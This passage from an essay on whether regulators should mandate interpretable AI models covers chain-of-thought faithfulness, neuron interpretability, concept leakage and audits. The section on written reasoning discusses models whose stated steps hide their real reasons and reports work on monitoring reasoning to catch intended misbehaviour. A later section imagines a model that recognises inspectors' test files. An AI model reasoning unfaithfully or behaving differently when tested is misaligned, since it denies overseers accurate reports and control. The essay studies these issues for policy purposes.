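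But these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. If an ordinary model cost $1 million to train and one cent per answer, the readable version would cost $100 million to $1 billion to train and $1 to $10 per answer. Better methods may narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues don't expect such models ever to match the efficiency of ordinary ones. They think training an interpretable frontier system this way would be infeasible, and suggest building research models up to the level of GPT-3, which dates from 2020.

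The work also takes people's time. The researchers spent about a day on each of three circuits, which they had chosen because they looked simple. They struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. More capable models might do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case more computing power wouldn't make them readable.

Later work supports the claim that sparse models are easier to read. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people can explain a substantial share of the nonzero weights one at a time, which isn't true of ordinary models. Explaining an answer would take much more than explaining individual weights, because the same weight can play different roles in different circuits.

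Gao and colleagues also tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one and translating between the two. In early tests, changing the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened the text changed the ordinary model's answer. This could be a cheaper way to study existing models. Under an architecture mandate, though, the ordinary model would still be a black box with a second model to explain it.

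### Reasoning written out in words

Many language models already have a weaker kind of transparency because they write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A model assessing a loan might list the applicant's debts, add them up and compare the total with her income. Anyone can read and check those steps, and the model needs no special concept layer to produce them.

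The written steps may not be faithful to the calculation that produces the answer, because, as Madsen and colleagues point out, ordinary training does nothing to make the two match. A model could refuse an applicant a loan because of her postcode but write three sensible paragraphs about her debts. The bank's staff would find nothing wrong with the paragraphs, and the applicant would contest the wrong reason.

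The text still has some value as evidence, because models use it. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of computation between one token and the next. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can read that result back and continue. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued that a model facing a hard enough problem has to use its written reasoning as working memory. This gives someone reading it a chance to notice that the model intends to misbehave, though they called this opportunity fragile.

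One threat to readable reasoning is latent reasoning, in which a model feeds its internal lists of numbers back into itself instead of writing words. A list of numbers can carry more information than a word, so latent reasoning might make models more capable, but it would leave people nothing to read. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure how well others can monitor a model's reasoning, and to weigh any loss of this ability when choosing architectures and training methods.

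Evidence from 2026 suggests that written reasoning can become less informative even without such a change. Anthropic found that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A more capable model can do more before it needs to write anything down. A law against latent reasoning would put little burden on developers today, since they could keep building models that write in words, but it couldn't make the models do their reasoning in those words.

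### Are ordinary networks readable already?

These drawbacks would matter less if people could learn to read ordinary networks after training. For years most researchers doubted this was possible, because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that a network has to store more concepts than it has neurons, so it packs several into each neuron.

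Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now thinks this was largely a mistake. He counted the positive and negative values of each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B separately. He estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and the remaining 2–4% are not yet understood. A project he started at OpenAI, published in 2023, had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He attributes the difference to better tools and more modern models.

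Some neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things started with one idea and later came to respond to related ones. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He warns that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many of a neuron's weak responses one includes.

In his work on image models, almost none of the neurons in the last layer of one older network made sense to people. After ordinary improvements to the network's design, with no change to its size or training data, 99–100% did. If language models behave similarly, some design choices may make them easier to read without a larger network or more training data.

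Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested these ideas on a language model with 35 billion parameters in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from Goodfire. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron responses in the parts they studied, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron examined. Using these descriptions, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage. This test was easier than it sounds because the comparison passages were random text, most of it unrelated to what the neuron responds to.

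In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron helps produce the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the Gospel writer. This role makes sense once someone has seen the output, but an automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention "John". So a reasonable description of a neuron can still omit what it contributes to a particular answer.

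### From a neuron to a decision

Understanding each neuron is like knowing what every employee of a large bank does. That would help an investigator, but to explain why the bank refused a particular loan, she would also need to know who worked on the application, what they told each other, and whose view prevailed.

A language model uses many neurons on each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply to Cammarata, measured how many neurons a model has to keep for its prediction error to rise by no more than 2.9%, the figure in the Goodfire paper. Larger models need more neurons, though these make up a smaller share of their total.

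| Family of models | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The largest Gemma model would use about 57 million neuron responses to write a 200-token refusal. Reading a description of each, at one per second, would take almost two years. This probably overstates the work, since an investigator would care about a few crucial words, and many of the neurons would handle grammar. The reply cites earlier work showing that small circuits of neurons can explain some behaviour faithfully. But an investigator would have to find the right circuit for each decision and show that nothing outside it mattered.

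A list of neuron descriptions also leaves out attention, the part of the network that determines which words influence which others. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of them had some connection with the fact.

These findings are already useful for narrower jobs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap picked out neurons that detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples.

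Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could make measurable progress on. Anthropic's team once aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but Lindsey writes that it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning and finding the cause.

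## Could an inspector tell whether a model complies?

An inspector could check a points table or a short rule list in an afternoon if the law specified which forms it allowed. A network that bases its decisions on named concepts would take her much longer, because its concept scores can carry information that the concepts' names don't suggest. Under a conditional mandate, she would also have to judge whether two models are equally accurate, and many hospitals and small lenders have too few past cases for her to tell.

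### Which models count as interpretable?

Suppose a legislature requires interpretable models for mortgages and a bank files a decision tree that asks each applicant ten yes-or-no questions. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that researchers used "transparent" for several different properties:

- **Simulatability:** a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time.
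- **Decomposability:** each input, number and step makes sense by itself.
- **Algorithmic transparency:** people understand the training method, for example that it always settles on the same formula.

The bank's tree could pass or fail the first test, depending on whether a person must be able to follow one decision or the entire model. An applicant can follow her own ten answers in a minute, but ten levels of questions can lead to 1,024 different endings, more than anyone can keep in mind at once. The law would have to specify which standard applies.

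Lipton concluded that no type of model is interpretable by nature. A linear formula with thousands of terms can be harder to follow than a small neural network. Rudin also doubts that one definition could fit every field. She describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to ones with a single light restriction, such as monotonicity, and wants the definition to stay broad so that each field can adapt it. A broad definition suits researchers, but a company that could be penalized needs to know in advance what the law forbids.

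A regulator could draw the line in three ways.

| Test | What the inspector does | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Size limit | Counts the factors or rules | A developer can pack many facts into one factor |
| List of approved types | Checks what kind of model it is | A model of an approved type can be enormous |
| Test on users | Asks people to work out the model's output | The result depends on the people and the cases |

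Size limits are the easiest to enforce. Rudin cites psychological research suggesting that people can handle about seven things at once, give or take two, and the seizure score has six factors. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability "an ill-defined concept", but it limits the depth of its decision trees so that a person can work through them. However, a limit of nine factors would exclude the additive models that nearly matched black boxes on credit data.

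A test on users comes closest to the law's purpose. For *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020), researchers asked people multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and counted the correct answers. They noted that no set protocol exists. Such a test might also approve the wrong models, since the results of Bell and colleagues' public policy study suggest that a black box with explanations could pass.

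Technical standards don't supply a threshold either. In September 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) published TS 6254, a specification on explainability. It offers a "non-exhaustive taxonomy and list of approaches" that companies can use to comply with regulations, including both post-hoc methods and inherently interpretable models. A draft from March 2025 defined a model as intrinsically interpretable if it holds its criteria and decision process "in an intelligible way in its structure or content". According to a note in the draft, a model with millions of parameters usually wouldn't qualify. That wording would exclude a large neural network but wouldn't settle whether the bank's tree qualifies.

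European standards for the AI Act are unfinished. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to cover transparency and human oversight, among other subjects. The work ran late, and in October 2025 CEN-CENELEC announced that they could skip the final vote on a standard if national members had backed the draft. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government summary from July, lists the standard on quality management as published and those on transparency and human oversight as still in development. According to StandICT.eu, the transparency standard isn't specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to limit how many factors a credit model may use.

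The best remedy is for each sector's regulator to write its own definition that combines the three tests. A mortgage regulator might allow points tables with up to ten factors and rule lists with up to eight rules. It could also require loan officers to work out the model's answer correctly for at least 18 of 20 files chosen by the inspector. A bank with a different design could apply for approval. The figures would be somewhat arbitrary, as speed limits are, but banks would know what they had to do.

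### A simple table with an opaque input

A model can meet any size limit and still hide most of its reasoning in one of its inputs. Suppose a bank files this table and refuses anyone who loses more than 70 points:

| Factor | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Missed payment in the past year | 40 |
| More than half of card limits in use | 25 |
| Behaviour index above 0.7 | 60 |

A neural network computes the behaviour index from two years of the applicant's bank transactions. A woman with heavy card use and an index of 0.74 loses 85 points. She can check the addition, but she can't find out why her index was 0.74 or whether the network made an error. The table isn't decomposable in Lipton's sense, which requires each input to be understandable too.

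A model can be presented as a readable table even though one of its inputs is an index computed by a neural network. An inspector can find such an input by tracing every input back to the original records. She can then remove the index and measure how accurate the table is without it. If the accuracy falls almost to the level of guessing, the table's decisions depend mostly on the network.

A sensible rule would allow a computed input only if a person could verify it independently, much like Rudin's exception for results that people can easily check. Banning every computed input would go too far, because people can check some of them. If a network reads an EEG and reports that discharges repeat on the left side of the brain, a neurologist can look at the recording and disagree. But nobody can compare an index of 0.74 with anything in the bank's files, so the rule would exclude it.

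### Concept scores that carry hidden information

Concept bottlenecks have a less obvious weakness, which researchers call leakage. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez) gives the example of a network that must classify animals using only the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the concepts can't distinguish them. But the network gives each concept a probability. When it recognises a cat, it may rate "fur" slightly above "tail", and do the reverse for a dog. The final step learns to tell the animals apart by comparing the two scores. Someone reading the scores would learn only that the animal probably has fur and a tail.

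Leakage can happen even when nobody is cheating. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a network on pictures of handwritten digits to recognise two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They had removed every four and five from the pictures, so the true answer was always no. They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two concept scores. If the scores had carried only the true answers, the second network would have done no better than chance, but it was right 69% of the time. The score for "is a four" reflects how closely a digit resembles a four, which helps identify the digit.

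The first network had never seen the odd-or-even task, so training the two stages separately doesn't prevent the problem. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues defined three unrelated concepts and asked whether at least two were true. A model with only two of the concepts scored 0.999 on the 0.5-to-1 scale, although the most anyone could score from the true values of those two is 0.875. The model did better because its values for the two concepts also contained information about the third.

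In the insurer's model, the score for "wet road" might also contain some information about the driver's age or home address, and a claims handler would have no reason to suspect it. Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. If the handler changes "wet road" from 0.8 to 1 because she knows it was raining, she also removes any other information the 0.8 contained, and the model's decision may get worse.

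Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal leakage. An inspector can use other checks:

| Check | Sign of leakage |
|---|---|
| Replace the network's concept scores with the true answers, and retrain the final step | The final step becomes less accurate |
| Try to predict one concept from the score for an unrelated one | The predictions are better than chance |
| Correct the wrong scores by hand | The decisions don't improve, or get worse |

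*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) quantifies the first check by training the same simple classifier once on the true concepts and once on the network's scores, then comparing the results. All three checks need test cases that people have labeled with the true concepts. An insurer with 30 concepts could pay for this labeling, but hardly anyone could do it for Steerling's 33,000.

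The best technical remedy is to make the network output only yes or no for each concept, so that 0.81 and 0.84 both become "yes". Havasi and colleagues say this stops leakage but lowers accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. They recover the lost accuracy by adding unnamed yes-or-no concepts, and estimate what share of the useful information the named concepts carry. A regulator could set a minimum for that share, or require the model to work without the unnamed concepts. The inspector would still need to run the checks, because Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can carry more information than expected.

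Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, thinks trying to eliminate leakage is misguided because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage may be too inaccurate to use. Espinosa Zarlenga would accept a model that leaks as long as its decisions improve when an expert corrects its concepts. That standard is reasonable for a doctor who wants a helpful tool, but it is too weak for a mandate because an applicant still couldn't see the leaked information that counted against her.

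### Are the two models equally accurate?

Rudin's conditional mandate would require an organisation that wants a black box to prove that no equally accurate interpretable model exists, which is hard to do. The proof CORELS provides covers only rule lists, not additive models or points tables. Rudin also says that finding the best small model is computationally hard in general.

A bank that wants to keep a model of several hundred trees has little reason to search thoroughly for an interpretable alternative. It could compare its model with a single decision tree built by a 1984 algorithm and report that the interpretable model was less accurate. Rudin warns that older methods of this kind may use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. The law would have to specify how thoroughly the bank must search.

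It would also have to specify what "equally accurate" means, and that determines how many past cases the inspector needs. Suppose the trees and a short rule list both judge the same past borrowers. On 90% of them, the two models are both right or both wrong. On the other 10%, only one is right. If that is the trees for 5.5% of borrowers and the rules for 4.5%, the trees are one percentage point more accurate. But a gap of that size could arise by luck in a small sample. The number of cases needed is roughly

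7.85 × share of cases where only one model is right ÷ (difference in accuracy)²

The figure 7.85 comes from two conventional choices, a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Detecting a difference of one percentage point therefore takes 7.85 × 0.10 ÷ 0.01², or about 7,850 cases.

| Difference to detect | Only one model right in 5% of cases | In 10% | In 20% |
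|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 980 | 1,960 | 3,900 |
| 1 point | 3,900 | 7,850 | 15,700 |
| 0.5 points | 15,700 | 31,400 | 62,800 |
| 0.1 points | 392,500 | 785,000 | 1,570,000 |

Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of cases needed. A large card company could meet any of these figures. The retest of the seizure score included 2,111 patients, enough to detect a difference of about two points if the models disagreed this way on 10% of patients. The test cases must also be ones that neither model saw in training. Lenders also have no outcomes for the people they refused, and the old model helped decide whom to refuse.

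When cases are scarce, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. If two models disagree on 10% of 1,000 cases, a real one-point advantage in accuracy would be statistically significant only about one time in six. A bank that must prove its black box is better will therefore usually lose, even when it is right. But if the regulator must prove that the simple model is equally good, the bank will usually win, because failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none. Proving that two equally accurate models are within one point of each other takes about as many cases as detecting a one-point difference.

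American lending law faced a similar problem under the effects test, before the CFPB removed it. A plaintiff generally had to show that a less discriminatory practice would have met the lender's business need, but the lender had the data and the model. Cautious lenders therefore trained many versions of a model themselves and looked for one that was fairer and almost as accurate. Regulators never set a figure for how much accuracy a lender had to give up. Developers could search for interpretable models in the same way, but they would face the same uncertainty if regulators again set no figure.

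A workable rule would make the bank do the search, since it has the data, and let outsiders challenge the result. The regulator could publish a list of current interpretable methods that the bank must try, using the same cleaned data and at least as much tuning as the trees received. The regulator would set the tolerance and the minimum number of test cases together, and small lenders and hospitals could pool their cases to reach that minimum. It would need to keep some cases secret for a final test, because if challengers try 100 rule lists on the same records, a few will look good by luck. The ECB already has banks' own validators compare complex models with other approaches, so part of this work is familiar to banks.

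### Is the filed model the one in use?

A bank might file a rule list but use a different model to make decisions. An inspector can begin by comparing the digital fingerprints of the filed list and the bank's copy. A digital fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Matching fingerprints show that the bank's copy is the one it filed, but not that the bank uses that copy to make decisions.

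An inspector can check whether a bank is using the model it filed by comparing a random sample of its past decisions with what the filed model would have decided. If the two differ in 1% of cases, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one mismatch (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If they differ in 0.1% of cases, she needs about 3,000 for the same chance. The check is much easier with an interpretable model. The inspector can apply a rule list by hand, and so can an applicant who has their own file and the published rules. With a black box, the inspector needs the exact software and every input in the right format.

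The check is only as reliable as the records. If the bank chooses which decisions to show her, it can leave out the bad ones, so she should draw some of the sample from applicants' own letters. She also needs logs that record the inputs at the time of each decision. A draft European standard on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went to national members for comment in May.

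Some mismatches will be innocent, because loan officers sometimes overrule the model. The bank should record a reason for each mismatch. The inspector should also ask what other programs affect the outcome. If a neural network decides which customers see the mortgage offer, people may lose their chance of a loan before the filed rules apply to them.

Models also change. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say existing guidance on model risk does not make clear what counts as a change to an AI model, especially one that updates itself as new data arrive. For a points table, the law could require a new filing whenever any factor, number of points or cut-off changes.

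Access is harder to get when the model comes from an outside company. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 British survey in which half the financial firms that responded only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from other companies. An inspector can't learn much about a model from a bank that has never seen it. The law could forbid regulated firms from buying a model unless the contract lets the inspector examine it, under seal if the vendor has a genuine trade secret.

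A shortage of skilled staff may be the biggest obstacle to inspection. Checking a points table takes only arithmetic and time, but checking for leakage, or judging whether a bank searched properly for a simpler model, takes people who could build these models themselves. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that supervisors may struggle even with inherently interpretable models. Regulators could share a laboratory for the difficult cases, much as accredited laboratories test American voting systems, while ordinary inspectors recalculate decisions from the filed tables.

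## Would testing and auditing opaque models work better than forbidding them?

Audits can work better than a ban when a regulator knows which harm to look for and can measure it. In one study of credit cards, a complex model that had to pass an audit predicted default better than a very simple model and had a smaller racial gap in approvals. But the simple model was a weak baseline, and the study assumed lenders would be honest with the auditor. Audits are less useful against faults nobody has thought of, and they don't give a defendant or borrower a rule to contest.

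### The usual advice to regulators

A mandate for interpretable models would go against the standing instructions to US agencies. Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, requires them, as far as feasible, to "specify performance objectives, rather than specifying the behavior or manner of compliance".

The order is still in force, and the Office of Management and Budget's *Pending EO 12866 Regulatory Review* lists a proposed rule that arrived for review on 2 December 2026. President Trump extended the order to independent regulatory agencies in February 2025, through an order in the Federal Register (2025). He also revoked President Biden's 2023 changes to the review process, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*. Regulation Writers' *EO12866 amended by EO14215*, an unofficial text of the amended order, shows the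 clause on performance objectives unchanged.

Another 2025 order would make it harder for an agency to issue a mandate, because it requires agencies to eliminate ten existing regulations for each new one (GW Regulatory Studies Center, *2025 Regulatory Year in Review*, 2026). These orders don't bind Congress, which could still pass a mandate.

The main reasons for preferring performance standards are cost and flexibility. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) reports on a workshop about such standards, attended by researchers and officials from a dozen agencies. A company can look for the cheapest way to meet a target, and the target still makes sense when technology changes. A list of approved model types would need revising whenever researchers invented a better type.

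Design standards and performance standards can be hard to tell apart. The Mercatus Center quotes a court that saw little difference between requiring that drivers be able to see in the dark and requiring that cars have lights. Coglianese and colleagues treat pure design and pure performance standards as the ends of a spectrum, with most real rules in between. A rule can prescribe a design but include an equivalency clause, which exempts a company that shows it can do as well by other means.

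A mandate for interpretable models could include such a clause, but its drafters would have to define "as well". If it meant accuracy, most black boxes would qualify and the mandate would have almost no effect. If it meant helping people find mistakes, a bank would have to show that refused applicants catch as many errors using its letters as they would using a short list of rules.

### When results are a poor guide

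Performance standards work best when an inspector can measure performance directly, for example with a monitor on a smokestack. The owner of a nuclear plant has to predict its safety with a simulation, because no one can wait for a meltdown to measure it. One workshop participant worried that companies would deceive themselves by interpreting their own simulations too favourably. Coglianese and colleagues suggest that a design standard might be better when the risk is high and existing technology works well.

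Lending models are harder to test than the tumour-finding software the FDA reviews, because defaults can take years to appear and lenders don't learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

Companies can also fake test results. In *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017), Coglianese recalls that Volkswagen evaded US emissions limits for seven years. A dishonest lender could likewise build a model that recognised an inspector's test files and treated them more generously than real applications.

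An honest company can meet a badly chosen target and still cause harm. US regulators once required medicine bottles that children couldn't open. Many adults struggled with the bottles too and left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning. Early air bag tests used dummies the size of an average man, and the air bags that passed put children and smaller adults at additional risk. A regulator that checks only a model's average accuracy could similarly miss harm to a small group of unusual applicants.

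There is little evidence on which kind of standard works better overall. Coglianese and colleagues searched the literature and asked other specialists, but found no systematic study comparing the effects of performance standards with those of other rules. In 2017 Coglianese still called the supposed superiority of performance standards "largely theoretical".

### A regulator, a lender and a summary

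Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, compare a ban with an audit in a mathematical model. A lender wants the most accurate credit score it can build. A regulator wants something slightly different, such as a smaller gap between racial groups or a score that holds up in a recession. The regulator can't follow a complex score, so it has two options:

- **Simple models only.** The lender must use a straight-line formula with a few factors. The regulator can read the whole formula and dictate every weight.
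- **An audit.** The lender may use any model, but the regulator sees a summary of it. The summary is the straight-line formula, again with a few factors, that best imitates the model's scores. The regulator decides what weights the summary must show.

The regulator moves first by setting the rule. The lender then builds the most accurate model that complies. Under an audit, its score for an applicant is

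regulator's weights × audited factors + whatever else the lender's own model would add

The regulator controls the first part, and the lender keeps full control of the second.

Sometimes the two sides disagree only about which people matter most. For example, a software company may care about patients everywhere, while a hospital cares about its own. Blattner and colleagues find that the regulator should then leave the model unrestricted. A flexible enough model can make the best prediction for every type of patient, so it suits both sides, whereas a simple model has to give up accuracy for some patients to gain it for others. This result assumes the developer has enough data to learn all those predictions.

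The harder case is when the two sides want different scores for the same person. Let *L* be the lender's ideal score and *R* the regulator's. Full transparency is at least as good as an audit when

smallest average of (*R* − *S*)² ≤ smallest average of (*L* − *R* − *T*)²

*S* and *T* can be any linear formulas with a few factors. The left side is what the regulator loses by insisting on a simple model, and the right side is the part of the disagreement that the audit can't correct. So a ban on complex models is better only if a few factors describe the regulator's ideal score at least as well as they describe its disagreement with the lender. That usually means the disagreement is very large or a simple model loses very little.

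### An example with four applicants

Suppose there are four equally common types of applicant, who differ in whether they have missed a payment and whether they have a credit line secured on their home. The lender underestimates how likely people with such a credit line are to default. The simple model and the audit can each use only one factor, missed payments. The table shows the predicted risk of default for each type.

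| Applicant | Regulator's ideal | Simple model | Audited model, lender 2 points too low | Audited model, lender 8 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payment, no credit line | 10% | 12% | 11% | 14% |
| No missed payment, credit line | 14% | 12% | 13% | 10% |
| Missed payment, no credit line | 22% | 26% | 23% | 26% |
| Missed payment, credit line | 30% | 26% | 29% | 26% |
| Average squared error, in points | 0 | 10 | 1 | 16 |

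All three models pass the audit because each predicts an average risk of 12% for people without a missed payment and 26% for people with one. The audited model is much closer than the simple one to what the regulator wants when the lender's bias is 2 points, but the simple model is closer when the bias is 8 points. The two are equally close at a bias of about 6.3 points.

If the regulator had audited the credit line instead of missed payments, it could have corrected the entire bias, even at 8 points, and the audited model would have matched the regulator's ideal. Blattner and colleagues call this a targeted audit because it covers the factors behind the disagreement. A general audit covers the factors that best summarise the model as a whole, and many explanation tools are designed to provide this kind of summary.

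### The test on credit card data

The team tested these policies on about 300,000 people who had opened a credit card in 2012. It trained boosted trees on 80% of them, using 518 factors from their credit files, and tested the models on the rest. The models predicted how likely each person was to repay over the next two years, and the team counted anyone with a predicted chance of at least 85% as approved. It inferred people's race and ethnicity from their names and addresses.

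The approval gap in the table is the difference in approval rates between the majority and minority groups. The simple model is a linear regression with five factors, and each audit also covers five factors.

| Model | Approval gap, in percentage points | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no audit | 4.5 | 0.093 |
| Complex, general audit | 0.9 | 0.103 |
| Complex, targeted audit | 0.0 | 0.103 |
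| Simple, lender sets the weights | 1.8 | 0.110 |
| Simple, regulator sets the weights | 1.0 | 0.114 |

Both audited models had a smaller gap than either simple model and predicted repayment more accurately. According to the paper's introduction, the simple model reduced the gap by only 1.0 point, but the results table shows that it reduced the gap to 1.0 point, or to 1.8 points if the lender sets the weights. The simple model therefore removed most of the gap, and its main disadvantage was lower accuracy.

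In a second test, the regulator cared about accuracy in a recession. The team added 50,000 people whom lenders had recently refused a card, and assumed that all of them would default in a recession and repay in good times. The audited models were more accurate in both cases than the simple model the regulator would have chosen. But in good times they were less accurate than the simple model the lender would have chosen, with errors of about 0.12 compared with 0.10.

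### How strong was the simple model?

Rudin and others who favour interpretable models would object to the five-factor regression because its error of 0.110 was higher than the 0.103 Blattner and colleagues got from a single commercial credit score. A regression with all 518 factors had an error of 0.096, close to the boosted trees' 0.093. Nobody could keep 518 weights in mind, but the result suggests that most of the accuracy didn't depend on complicated interactions between factors. The team repeated the comparison with 10 and 20 factors and reported the same pattern, but they didn't test an additive model or a well-designed points system.

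Under their condition for preferring transparency, if an interpretable model can come very close to the regulator's ideal, the left side of the inequality is almost zero, and even a small disagreement that the audit can't correct makes transparency the better choice. On the public credit data discussed earlier, additive models were nearly as accurate as the best black boxes. The theory therefore makes the choice depend on how much accuracy a good interpretable model would lose, which Rudin and her critics were already arguing about, so it doesn't refute her.

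The targeted audit also reduced the boosted trees' accuracy, so that they predicted repayment no better than the single commercial score, despite using hundreds of factors. The paper doesn't report that score's approval gap, so it's unclear whether a much simpler model could have given a lender the same accuracy and equality.

### What the auditor has to know

The audit in this study demands more than a check on results. The regulator dictates how strongly certain factors may count in the summary, so the policy falls between a performance standard and a design standard. To find the right weights, the team trained the regulator's ideal model on the same data as the lender's. A real regulator would need that data and people who could build such a model. To target the audit, it would also have to know in advance what it disagreed with the lender about.

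The lender has to submit the model it actually uses and let the regulator calculate the summary correctly. In an earlier draft, Blattner and colleagues assumed that failing the audit would carry an infinite penalty, so no lender would risk failing. Real penalties are finite, and Volkswagen risked them when it cheated on emissions tests.

A regulator could fine lenders for bad results, such as too many defaults, instead of examining their models. Blattner and colleagues argue against relying on fines alone, because high defaults may come from reckless lending or from an unexpected recession. A lender that expected a fine in either case might refuse every risky applicant, including many who would have repaid. Their case for complex models therefore still requires a regulator to examine the models before lenders use them.

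### Can full explanations harm customers?

A different economic model suggests that even a duty to explain can backfire. Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, imagine two companies that compete on price, quality and explanations. A customer's benefit from buying is

taste for quality × quality − price − *t*(1 − *ξ*) × distance

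Here *ξ* is how much the company explains, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything), and *t* is how much poor explanations bother customers. "Distance" is how far the company's explanations are from the kind this customer wants.

If the law requires full explanations, *ξ* is 1 and the last term disappears, so customers choose only by quality and price. In the model, the weaker company in such a market cuts its quality to the minimum and charges half its rival's price. Mohammadi and colleagues find that full explanations can leave both companies and customers worse off than partial ones. They also find that requiring companies to explain their systems often benefits society, but that letting them opt out can work equally well.

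This is weak evidence against an architecture mandate. The model concerns how much companies explain, and it assumes that explaining costs nothing and doesn't affect accuracy. It also assumes that every customer buys from one of the two companies, so nobody is refused, and that explanations are pleasant to have but never help anyone correct a mistake. The model may apply to customers choosing between lenders, but it leaves out the refused applicants whom explanation laws mainly exist to help.

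### Faults nobody thought to test for

In *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (2019), the law professor Katherine Strandburg considers what happens when officials adopt a tool they can't understand. She points out that people can read an ordinary rule before it takes effect and imagine cases where it would go wrong. With an opaque model, they can examine the data and the test results but not the reasoning.

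Her main example is a neural network that did very well in tests at deciding which pneumonia patients needed hospital care. Researchers also trained a less accurate but readable model on the same records, and found that it rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals had routinely sent these patients to intensive care, where treatment worked well enough that the records linked asthma to good outcomes. Testing on more patients from the same hospitals wouldn't have revealed the fault, because those with asthma had received the same treatment.

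A targeted audit could have caught the problem, but only if someone had thought to ask about asthma. The project's experts could have foreseen it but didn't.

The hospital could perhaps have kept the readable model to look for harmful patterns and used the network for patients. The researchers saw a danger in this because the network fitted the records more closely, so it might have learned other harmful patterns that the readable model didn't contain.

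Post-hoc tools can find some faults of this kind. Strandburg describes a model that distinguished wolves from dogs in photographs. Nearly all the wolves in its training pictures were standing in snow, and once people saw explanations of its answers, almost all realised it was relying on the snow. She doubts that such tools can replace reading a rule, because people are poor at guessing where an opaque model's blind spots are.

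Strandburg nevertheless opposes a general ban. She thinks it would deprive society of useful tools, and that agencies and courts might respond by interpreting their duties to explain more narrowly. She would instead require agencies to publish everything about an opaque tool that people can understand, including:

- what it predicts, such as arrest for any crime when the judge really wants to know about serious crime;
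- which facts it uses;
- how officials should combine its output with other information;
- where its training data came from and how it performed in tests.

An advocacy group could use this list to find many problems without following the model's calculations. Trade secrecy would not excuse an agency from publishing the first three items. But Strandburg accepts that, for some decisions, the public may reject an opaque tool no matter how well it has done in tests.

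### When a person needs the rule itself

The strongest candidates for a transparency requirement are decisions in which someone has a right to argue her case and an official has to weigh what she says. As Strandburg explains, a court can apply a fixed blood alcohol limit without understanding why it is 0.08%, but a judge can't sensibly depart from a recommended sentence without knowing what it was based on.

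Suppose a bail judge receives a high risk score for a woman who has just found a job. If the score comes from a points table that doesn't include employment, the judge can see that and give her some credit for the job. If it comes from a neural network that has passed an audit, the judge may know that employment was an input but not how much it affected her score, so he could count the job twice or not at all. A tool such as SHAP would estimate the effect, but another tool might give a different estimate.

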